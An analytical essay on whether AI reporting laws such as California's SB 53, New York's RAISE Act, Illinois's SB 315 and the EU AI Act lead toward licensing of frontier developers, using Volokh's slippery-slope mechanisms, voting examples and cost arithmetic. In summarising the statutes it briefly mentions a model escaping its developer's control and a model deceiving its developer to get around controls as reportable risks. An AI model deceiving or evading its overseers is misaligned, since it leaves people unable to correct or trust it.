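# Mechanisms of the slippery slope from reporting duties to licensing of AI developers

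## The objection, and what separates reporting from licensing

AI transparency laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union's duties of this kind have applied since August 2025. California enacted the first American law aimed specifically at frontier developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Under all of these laws, a company may train and release a model without permission. Licensing would make an activity such as training or release unlawful until an authority approved the developer or the model, and the authority could refuse approval or withdraw it later.

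One common objection to the transparency laws is that requiring AI developers to report is the first step towards requiring them to get a licence. This is a slippery slope argument. A slippery slope here means any process in which adopting one measure materially raises the chance that other people will adopt a stricter one, which is about as broadly as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh uses the phrase. Whether the prediction is right doesn't depend on whether licensing is a good idea. Someone who wants AI developers to be licensed can accept the prediction and support the reporting law because of it.

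### How the critics put it

As California's legislature prepared to vote on Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), AI companies opposed it as "the first step down an onerous slippery slope", according to the Semafor column *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). They opposed it even though it was more modest than the bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. OpenAI had warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. Albergotti wrote that the act seemed a simple safeguard but left the state unable to do much without long legal battles.

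"Slippery slope" is Albergotti's summary of the companies' position, while the comparison with CEQA is OpenAI's own. A slippery slope would lead to a second, stricter law, whereas the trouble Albergotti describes with CEQA came from litigation under the first law. There is less room for such litigation under SB 53, because only the state's Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties (though employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing), and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue. If a modest reporting duty does become more onerous in the way OpenAI feared, it will probably happen by some other path, which OpenAI's slogan doesn't specify.

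The industry was divided. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic, another frontier developer, supported the bill because it would formalise what it and other companies already did. That is a fair answer to complaints about the bill's present burden, but it does not address the prediction that licensing will follow, since a law that adds nothing to a company's workload can still change what legislators consider next. An analyst for the Chamber of Progress, whom Albergotti also cites, complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", a criticism whose merit does not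 depend on whether anyone later proposes a licence.

None of these critics is reported to have specified what reporting duties would lead to. "Onerous" could mean compulsory audits, safety standards with heavy fines, or a licence.

### From disclosure to permission

Several arrangements fall between a company publishing what it likes and a company having to wait for a permit. The table orders them by how much control officials have.

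| Step | What the developer must do | What the authority may refuse | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Nothing; it publishes what it chooses | Nothing | Criticism, but no penalty for silence |
| Reporting duty | Publish or file set information, such as a safety framework or an incident report | Nothing; officials can only object that a document is missing, late or false | A civil penalty |
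| Registration | Enter its name and basic facts on an official list and keep them current | An incomplete or false filing, but not the developer | A penalty, often by the day, until it files |
| Audit | Hire an independent examiner, open its records and publish the findings | Nothing; the auditor can report a failure but cannot stop a release | A penalty for skipping the audit; the findings may expose other breaches |
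| Binding standards | Meet a rule about the model or its safeguards | Nothing in advance; officials act once they find a breach | Penalties, and in some designs an order to stop |
| Licensing | Apply, show that it meets the conditions, and wait | The application, and later the continued licence | The activity itself is unlawful |

Legislatures can skip steps or combine them, so the table is no forecast of the order in which laws arrive.

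Licensing differs from the other rules because a developer cannot release its model until officials act. If the responsible office is short of staff and leaves a file unopened for three months, the developer has to wait. Under a reporting, registration or audit rule, it could release the model in the meantime without breaking the law. Under binding standards it could also go ahead, at its own risk, and the state would later have to find and prove a breach.

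Registration is the easiest step to mistake for licensing, because legislators write both as a ban on operating without a certain document. But a licensing authority can refuse a company on the merits, while a registrar must accept any complete and truthful filing, whatever they think of the company's safety work. If a legislature let the registrar reject filings on the merits, registration would become licensing with very little change in the wording of the law.

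The burden on a company need not follow the same order. A strict standard can keep a model off the market as effectively as a refused licence, while a licensing office that approved every applicant within a day would impose little burden. Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that developers wait for official approval that no law requires. In that case, the statutes contain at most a reporting duty.

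### What the reporting laws require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sorts companies by two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

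Large frontier developers carry most of the duties. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it, protect their models from theft and respond to incidents. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

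Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on each new model and tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of critical incident involve harm that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

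The penalty clause sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. No official can use the Act to delay a release. A developer may publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, and the Office of Emergency Services has no duty or power to approve the report.

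SB 53 does contain one element of a binding standard, because it requires a company to follow the framework it writes. The company decides which standards and methods go into that framework (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). It can also weaken the framework later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

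New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set a binding standard. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

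The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban and adopts California's definitions and thresholds. It gives developers less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and may add further reporting or publication requirements by regulation.

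New York also added a registration duty that SB 53 lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's running costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The office can require other information in the statement, and can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false. This is registration and not licensing, because the Act does not let the office reject a truthful filing on the grounds that it considers the company unsafe. A full year of daily fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company under the duty, though the company would also owe its unpaid share of the office's costs and could face other penalties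 under the Act.

Illinois added an annual audit requirement that neither California nor New York has. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026), and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law built on the same core template. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps California's thresholds and New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties. A filing duty like New York's, with yearly renewal and the same daily fine, begins on 1 January 2027. The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028, as does the audit requirement, under which each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

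The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A bad audit does not stop the company from operating, but it may give the Attorney General grounds to sue, since a developer's failure to follow its own framework is a violation.

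The European Union's rule is broader and less precise. Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), these are models that reach 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and any others that the European AI Office designates. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, which CSIS lists as ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to a person's health, rights or property.

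Article 55 requires providers not only to report incidents but also to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds that they must notify the Commission. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that an amending regulation of July 2026 gave companies more time on other parts of the Act but did not defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine providers of such models began on 2 August 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. European law thus already combines reporting and notification with binding standards, but Article 55 still does not require providers to wait for approval.

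### Reporting and licensing in one programme

Critics who suspect that reporting and licensing belong to a single plan can cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued that regulation of frontier models needed at least three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into what developers were doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply with the standards. To secure compliance, a government might empower a supervisory authority to identify and punish violations, or it might license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development.

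Anderljung and colleagues wanted disclosure, monitoring and whistleblower protection partly to give regulators the information to pick the right targets and design effective tools. On this plan, reporting provides the information that later regulation needs, which is close to what the critics fear. But they also called industry self-regulation an important first step, though probably an insufficient one. They warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly, and they conceded that their definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for regulatory use. They added that being listed as a contributor to the white paper did not mean agreeing with every claim in it.

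Some of those involved have since changed their position. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. Two years later, it cited CEQA, California's environmental review law, in a warning to the state about a bill that did not require a licence. If there was a programme to introduce licensing in 2023, it had lost one of its most prominent backers by the time a reporting law came to a vote.

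The bills of the following years also became milder. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, as well as annual independent audits, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. By that description, even SB 1047 imposed audits and binding standards rather than licensing. Lawmakers further scaled back its successor, SB 53, as it moved through the legislature. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, they removed an audit requirement due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.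 CSIS, reviewing the record to June 2026, concludes that the heaviest proposals failed and the moderate ones became law.

So the call for licensing came before the American reporting laws, which were largely what legislators could still pass. This history is evidence against the idea that reporting was the first step in a sequence its sponsors controlled, but it is weaker evidence about what the laws will lead to. When the Californian legislature passed SB 53, it found that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It had in mind covering more companies and did not mention requiring permission.

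The Illinois audit requirement is the critics' best evidence so far, but it is ambiguous. Nine months after California enacted a reporting law without an audit requirement, Illinois enacted a law on the same template with one, which looks like a second step. But legislators wanted audits before any American state had a frontier reporting law. SB 1047 contained an audit requirement in 2024, and according to CSIS, so did the first version of RAISE and the drafts of SB 53 from July 2025 until shortly before it passed. The dates fit two explanations. The California and New York laws may have helped cause the Illinois requirement by giving lawmakers there a finished text to build on. Or the people who had asked for audits in Sacramento and Albany may have kept asking until a legislature agreed.

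The same difficulty applies to licensing, where more is at stake. That some people want both reporting and licensing does not show that one causes the other. A reporting law could even make licensing less likely, since supporters of licences may press harder for them when there is no such law, and their colleagues may regard the matter as settled once there is one. The objection holds only if licensing is more likely with the reporting law than without it. The 2023 proposals cannot establish that, because the people who favoured licensing did so before there was any reporting law that could have influenced them.

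## How a first law can make a stricter one more likely

A reporting law can lead to a licensing law only if somebody proposes the second law and some legislators vote for it who would otherwise have voted against it. For de facto licensing, officials and companies have to start behaving differently. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) examines how a first decision could bring about such changes. Volokh uses "slippery slope" for any case in which a first decision, A, makes it materially more likely that others will take a second one, B, to which a supporter of A objects.

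Volokh argues that the people who decide on the second law may not be the same people who decided on the first. This is his answer to a common reply to slippery slope arguments, that if we can stop at reporting today, we can stop there tomorrow. Those who want reporting without licensing may help to pass the reporting law and then lose the vote on licensing. A clear line between the two laws gives them little protection, because other people will decide whether to stop at it.

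The Philosophy Compass survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* separates logical slopes from empirical ones. It describes a logical slope as a claim that A and B do not differ in any way that matters, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. That claim fails for AI reporting and licensing, because licensing gives an official the power to refuse and reporting does not. An empirical slope is a prediction that B will follow A, which could be right despite this obvious difference.

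### Volokh's six routes from registration to confiscation

Volokh's main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to gun confiscation. He lists six ways in which it might:

- People may come to see owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants, and not as a right.
- Registration may seem too small a change to fight over, and a series of small changes may add up to something close to confiscation.
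- A victory on registration may make the gun-control movement look powerful, so that more legislators vote with it next time.
- If registering is enough of a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, and gun owners will have fewer votes with which to resist confiscation.
- A register would tell the police which houses to search. Confiscation would then cost less, and more voters might think it worthwhile.
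- A register might also give the police a legal basis for searching. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids them to search every house for guns, but an entry in the register might give a judge sufficient grounds to issue a warrant for one owner's home.

Volokh thought only the last two were "fairly plausible" in this case. Neither requires anyone to change their mind about whether confiscation is right. He also describes ways registration could make confiscation less likely. It might rouse gun-rights groups to fight harder, or it might work so badly that some supporters of gun control lose faith in gun control.

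Volokh's verdict is a judgement made without case studies. He says he would have liked to include some, but it is generally very hard to tell whether one law caused another or whether the second would have come anyway. The verdict is also specific to guns, which are easy to hide in private homes. He expects other mechanisms to be more plausible in other fields, so his doubts about these four don't rule them out for AI.

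### Slopes as chains of arguments

Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats a slippery slope as a chain of arguments because legislators and judges usually have to justify what they do. Accepting one argument in the chain makes people more likely to accept another. Rizzo and Whitman say a slippery slope argument needs an acceptable first decision, an unacceptable later one, and a process by which the first makes the second more likely.

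One of their examples is public healthcare. Once taxpayers pay for everyone's treatment, other people's unhealthy habits cost them money. An argument for regulating diets that would not have persuaded them before may now do so, even though their underlying preferences are the same.

Even if a first law makes a stricter one cheaper to enforce, as Volokh argues it can, the stricter law still needs an argument that it is worth having. The argument for an AI reporting law is roughly that frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe and that the public should know what developers are doing about it. The argument for licensing also relies on the claim about catastrophe, but it adds the claim that officials can tell which models are too dangerous to release. A legislature that passes a reporting law has probably accepted the claim about catastrophe, but it has not accepted the claim about officials.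 A critic who expects the reporting law to lead to licensing has to explain why it would make the claim about officials easier to accept.

Rizzo and Whitman expect more slippage when the accepted reasons for a rule are vague, or when they are clear in theory but people lack the information to apply them. California's definition of catastrophic risk has both features. It specifies the size of the harm precisely but requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and nobody has good data on how likely a particular model is to cause such harm. People who agree on the definition could therefore disagree widely about which models it describes and what the state should do with them.

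They also distinguish a slippery slope argument from a slippery slope event, the slide itself. If enough people believe the argument, they may block the first law, and then there is no slide. This complicates the historical evidence, because when people warn of a slide and none follows, the warning may have been wrong or it may have prevented the slide.

### When to oppose the first law

Suppose someone likes the reporting law but opposes licensing. Volokh says this person should ask how much they like the reporting law, how much they dislike licensing, and how likely the reporting law is to lead others to support licensing. Assigning numbers to the answers gives a decision rule.

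Let *v* be the value of the reporting law on its own merits and *L* the loss if licensing arrives. Let *p* be the chance of licensing if the reporting law passes and *q* the chance if it does not. Passing the law is then worth *v* − *pL*, and rejecting it is worth −*qL*. Our voter should oppose the reporting law only if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *v*.

The difference *p* − *q* is the slippage probability. If the reporting law is worth 1 and licensing would be a loss of 20, the break-even slippage probability is 1/20, or 5 percentage points. Suppose the chance of licensing without the reporting law, *q*, is 10%. If the law raises that chance to a *p* of 13%, the expected loss is 0.6 and the law is still worth having. If *p* is 18%, the expected loss is 1.6 and the voter should oppose the law. Multiplying the whole 18% by 20 would give 3.6, but this would wrongly attribute to the reporting law the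 10% chance of licensing that existed without it.

The break-even point depends heavily on how bad licensing would be. It is 1 percentage point if the loss from licensing is 100, and 25 points if the loss is 4. So two people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about the reporting law. The calculation assumes that the reporting law keeps its value after licensing is introduced. If licensing made the reports redundant, the break-even point would be slightly lower.

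For someone who wants licensing, *L* is negative and slippage is a benefit. Someone who opposes licensing has an extra reason to support the reporting law if it makes licensing less likely. Someone who opposes both laws on their merits doesn't need the rule. *Slippery Slope Arguments* similarly argues that honesty requires people who object to the first step in itself to say so, and to offer the slope only as a further argument.

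Some evidence suggests that people weigh slippery slope arguments in roughly this way. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, asked 60 psychology students to rate four of these arguments from 0 to 10, on subjects ranging from identity cards to voluntary euthanasia. The students found an argument more convincing when it described a likely route to the bad outcome, and also when the outcome was worse. If they had been multiplying the two, likelihood should have mattered more for the worse outcomes, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect of that kind. They suspect that their sample was too small to detect it. Their analysis also uses the chance of the outcome if the first step is taken, which is *p*, whereas the decision depends on *p* − *q*, so an argument could score well in the experiment and still give no good reason to oppose the first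 law.

### Why there is often no slope

For many distributions of opinion, the slippage probability is zero or negative. The three options lie on a line, with no law at one end, reporting in the middle and licensing at the other. A voter has single-peaked preferences if they have a favourite point on the line and, in either direction, the further an option is from that point, the less they like it. Volokh argues that slippery slopes are unlikely if all voters have single-peaked preferences, are fully rational and have unlimited time for politics.

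Any voter who prefers licensing to reporting must have licensing as their favourite. Their favourite cannot be reporting, and it cannot be no law, because reporting is closer to no law than licensing is. They rank no law last, because it is further from licensing than reporting is. They would therefore have voted for licensing even if there had been no reporting law, so the reporting law adds no votes for licensing.

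A reporting law may even reduce the number of votes for licensing. For example, 35 of 100 voters might rank licensing first, reporting second and no law last, while another 20 rank reporting first, licensing second and no law last. The other 45 prefer both no law and reporting to licensing. If the choice is between licensing and no law, licensing wins by 55 votes to 45. But once a reporting law is in place, the group of 20 prefers keeping it, so licensing gets only 35 votes and its opponents are better off than if they had blocked the reporting law.

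The proof assumes that preferences stay fixed. If the reporting law changes people's attitudes or the cost of licensing, the result may be different.

### A vote in which slippage occurs

A first law can lead to a stricter one even if no voter's preferences change, as long as some voters like the middle option least. Volokh calls such preferences multi-peaked. Suppose 100 voters rank the options as follows.

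| Voters | Ranking, best to worst | Reporting or no law? | Licensing or reporting? | Licensing or no law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No law, reporting, licensing | No law | Reporting | No law |
| 15 | Reporting, no law, licensing | Reporting | Reporting | No law |
| 40 | Licensing, reporting, no law | Reporting | Licensing | Licensing |
| 15 | No law, licensing, reporting | No law | Licensing | No law |
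| Result | | Reporting, 55 to 45 | Licensing, 55 to 45 | No law, 60 to 40 |

If a legislator proposes licensing at the outset, it loses by 40 votes to 60. If someone proposes reporting first, it passes by 55 to 45, and a later proposal to replace reporting with licensing also passes by 55 to 45. The voters end up with a law they would have rejected at the outset, even though none of them has changed their mind.

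Licensing passes because of the 15 voters in the bottom row. They would prefer no law, but they prefer licensing to reporting, perhaps because they think reports are useless without powers to act on them. They vote against the reporting law and then, once it has passed, for licensing. If five of them preferred reporting to licensing, the second vote would be a 50–50 tie and licensing would not pass.

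Rizzo and Whitman give a more extreme example. A 51% majority votes for more generous welfare, and a different 51% majority then votes to restrict immigration so that newcomers cannot share in it. Yet 98% of the population would have preferred to have neither policy.

In these examples, the 100 voters prefer no law to licensing by 60 to 40, so they should be able to repeal the licensing law. Volokh avoids this problem in some of his own examples by requiring 55% of the vote for any change. A threshold would not help here, because any that let the first two changes pass with 55 votes would also let the repeal pass with 60, so something else must keep licensing in place.

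Rizzo and Whitman point out that reversing a policy is often costly. In Volokh's example of street cameras, some voters oppose the cameras because of the expense but see no reason to remove them once the money has been spent. If the 15 voters in the bottom row felt the same way about a licensing office, the repeal would get only 45 votes. Without some such cost, or legislative leaders who refuse to hold the vote, licensing would be only a temporary stage in a cycle of policies.

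Whether any real legislature is divided like this is an empirical question. Volokh suggests that a survey, or general political knowledge, might show that too few people have multi-peaked preferences on an issue for slippage to be likely. A critic who relies on this mechanism should be able to identify legislators who oppose a reporting law now but would vote to replace it with licensing if it passed.

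### Good first laws that fail

The 15 voters in the second row of the table have the most to regret, because they rank reporting first and licensing last, and voting for reporting gets them licensing. If they foresee this, they should vote against the reporting law, which then fails by 40 votes to 60. They then keep their second choice instead of getting their last.

That is sensible for them, but it means no reporting law passes even though 55 of the 100 voters would prefer one to nothing. Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases like this, where a first law that is good in itself fails because some of its natural supporters fear a second. With the values used earlier, a slippage probability of only 6 percentage points would turn a supporter into an opponent.

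One remedy Volokh discusses is a constitutional right that rules out the second law. People who trust the courts to protect gun ownership have less reason to fear registration, so a right can make modest regulation easier to pass. For AI, this would be a constitutional bar on requiring permission to release a model. But Volokh warns that recognising a right can also shift opinion against the first law. Judges who came to see releasing a model as a protected freedom might start to doubt the reporting duties too.

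Legislators can also write a promise into the first law. Volokh's example is a law that permits red-light cameras but bars the state from fining a car's owner for another driver's offence. A reporting law could say that officials may not use it to delay a release. A later legislature could repeal the promise, but it would have to do so openly, and Volokh thinks such a promise would have at least some moral or political influence.

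The two sides could also strike a bargain in which each wins something, such as a new gun control together with the relaxation of an old one. This is meant to keep either side from looking like the clear winner and gaining momentum. It would not affect the 15 voters in the bottom row, whose votes do not depend on who seems to be winning.

The state could also make the second law expensive to carry out. Volokh suggests, for example, buying street cameras that cannot work with face-recognition software. The AI equivalent might be sending the reports to an office with no technical staff, but that office would also learn less from them, which would make the reporting law less useful.

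Rizzo and Whitman add supermajority requirements to the list. In the 100-voter example, requiring 56 votes for any new law would stop licensing, but it would also stop reporting. Requiring 56 votes only for licensing would let the reporting law pass and still block licensing. If this requirement were in an ordinary statute, a later majority could repeal it and then pass licensing, so it would probably have to be in a constitution.

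### Testing a claimed mechanism

Volokh thinks the bare warning "slippery slope" deserves its bad reputation because it is too abstract to persuade anyone. He recommends naming the concrete mechanism and telling a plausible story about the steps. For AI reporting laws, a critic (or a hopeful supporter of licensing) should be able to answer four questions.

- What is the channel? A list of developers might make enforcement cheaper, and an alarming incident report might create demand for controls. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.
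- Who would vote or act differently? In the example above it is 15 identifiable voters. For de facto licensing it might be an official who starts commenting on safety frameworks before release, and a company that starts waiting for the comments. If nobody's vote or conduct changes, the reporting law has not brought licensing any closer.
- Would they have done the same without the reporting law? This is the difference between *p* and *p* − *q*, and it is usually the hardest question to answer, as the case of Illinois's audit requirement shows.
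- Could the effect run the other way? A reporting law may satisfy people who would otherwise have voted for licensing, or it may provoke developers into organising against any further regulation. Blocking the law carries risks too, since Volokh notes that a public which thinks something must be done may respond by demanding the stricter measure.

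## Lower costs of enforcement

A licensing regime is expensive to set up. Officials have to find the companies it covers, decide what to ask them, collect the answers and hire people who can judge them. If the government has already paid for some of this under a reporting law, adding licensing costs less, and a legislator who opposed it only because of the cost may now vote for it. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. It can happen even if nobody changes their mind about whether licensing is right or treats the reporting law as a precedent.

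### One legislator's arithmetic

Suppose a legislator thinks licensing would be worth 10 to the state but would cost 12 to set up from scratch, so they vote against it. A reporting law then passes, and implementing it covers 4 of the 12. Licensing now costs only 8 more, so the legislator has reason to vote for it, although they still think it is worth 10.

Only legislators who value licensing at between 8 and 12 change their votes. Those above 12 would have supported it anyway, and those below 8 still oppose it. If most legislators strongly favor or strongly oppose licensing, a saving of 4 will change very few votes.

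This arithmetic leaves out the benefits of licensing that the reporting law may already provide. If it provides 3 of the 10, licensing adds only 7 and still costs 8, so our legislator stays opposed. A reporting law makes licensing more attractive only if it covers more of the cost of licensing than of the benefit. If transparency will do most of what a licence would do, as some people say, that is a reason to expect little slippage by this route.

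Volokh illustrates the mechanism with a vote on street cameras. In his example, 20% of voters oppose cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. Three in ten voters in each of the last two groups vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets only 42% at first, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs nothing extra, and it passes with 60%.

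The example works because the cameras account for the whole expense of face recognition. If installing them had removed the objection for only a third of the people who wanted face recognition but opposed its cost, support would have risen from 42% to 48%, and the proposal would have failed. Similarly, how much a reporting law would increase support for licensing AI developers depends largely on how much of the cost of licensing the law covers.

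### What reporting supplies

Volokh suggests asking whether a first law gives the government information, tools, experience or legal power that would make a later law cheaper to enforce. The table applies this test to the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, covering nine things an AI licensing authority would need.

| What licensing needs | Does a reporting law supply it? | What is left to pay for |
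|---|---|---|
| A list of developers | Yes in New York, Illinois and the EU, through filing or notification duties | Finding smaller developers and any that hide |
| Legal definitions and thresholds | Mostly | A rule on which updates to a model need a new licence |
| Documents to review | Partly; companies publish frameworks and reports, but largely choose what goes into them | Full test results in a form that officials can compare |
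| Incident channels | Yes | Linking incidents to the conditions of a licence |
| Expert staff | Partly; someone has to receive the reports, and New York is creating an office | People who can challenge a company's tests |
| Test capacity | No, although Illinois will require outside audits of compliance | Secure access to models, computing power and well-designed tests |
| A standard of acceptable risk | No; the American laws let each company write its own framework | A test that a model can pass or fail |
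| Power to refuse | No | A new statute |
| Appeals | No; a company that needs no approval has no refusal to appeal against | A fast procedure for rejected applicants |

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined the feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They describe registration as infrastructure for other rules. Incident reports, for example, are hard to use unless officials can tell which ones concern the same model, and a register lets them identify each model. American regulators also often make registration a condition of applying for a licence. Arms manufacturers must register with the State Department before they can get an export licence, although registration alone gives them no right to export.

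A licensing authority would find a register useful, but this does not show that having a register makes licensing more likely, because a legislature that wanted licensing could create both in the same statute. An existing register would save only the cost of setting one up at that point.

Guha and colleagues also explain why disclosure takes officials little effort to enforce. Officials can ask for everything "relevant" or "material" without understanding how a model works, and the company has to collect the information. Licensing requires officials to review the application and reach a decision. An office can therefore run a disclosure scheme for years without acquiring the skills that licensing would require.

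The documents may also be less useful than they look. Guha and colleagues cite a study of American clinical trials which found that almost 55% of the sampled trials broke federal rules on reporting results. The law allowed penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided punishing anyone. If officials treat AI reports the same way, a later licensing authority will not be able to rely on them. Enforcement is not always so lax or ineffective, however. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

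Some of the savings go to the companies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that regulated firms often have to set up compliance departments to produce data and deal with the regulator. A developer that has already hired such a team for its transparency reports would find it easier to apply for a licence, and might oppose licensing less strongly. A legislator who doesn't want taxpayers to fund licensing could also propose extending the charge on developers that pays for New York's office.

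### What licensing would still cost

Carpenter and Ezell's paper is about approval regulation, which the US Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines. The regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. American AI reporting laws require companies to describe their testing but do not prescribe a programme of experiments, so approval regulation would add most of this cost. The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the additional cost there should be smaller.

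The power to refuse approval also gives companies a reason to test more and to use the methods the regulator wants. Without that power, officials may receive reports for years and still lack the kind of evidence that could justify a refusal.

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the greatest obstacle to approving AI models in this way. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, for instance, and can measure how often it occurs in large samples of patients, but evaluators of AI models have to imagine harms that have never happened. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

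Reporting might reduce this cost by giving officials experience. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules can produce lessons for later reforms, such as how to define the regulated systems and which tests are informative. Volokh gives a similar example from education, where a limited school choice programme may show officials how to run a larger one. But he adds that if the limited programme is a total failure, voters may become more sceptical of the larger one. Likewise, if officials cannot make sense of the safety frameworks they receive, this will weaken the case for letting them decide which models to allow.

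In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, closely oversee how companies apply them, and move towards specific rules over time. They assume that regulators currently have limited expertise and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Regulators could draw on the frameworks that companies now have to publish when writing those rules. This is probably the most valuable saving from reporting, because the missing standard is one of the most expensive items in the table. However, a legislature could also make such a standard binding and punish companies that break it, without requiring licences.

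The history of American drug law shows that enforcement costs may fall largely for reasons other than earlier regulation. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not veto new drugs. Congress added review before sale in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell attribute these changes to crises combined with advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials. The 1906 Act may have given officials useful experience, but it did not fund the science that let them judge a drug. Carpenter and Ezell also say there is no systematic evidence that regulation moves in only one direction.

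*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Because it supports licensing, it is unlikely to exaggerate the difficulties, which it grades as shallow, blurry or deep. The number of firms to regulate is a shallow challenge, because few can afford to train a frontier model. Recruiting experts is a blurry one. The deep challenges are specifying the requirements a safe model must meet and showing that a particular model meets them. A list of developers therefore helps with a problem that was already fairly easy, and the American reporting laws do little about either deep challenge.

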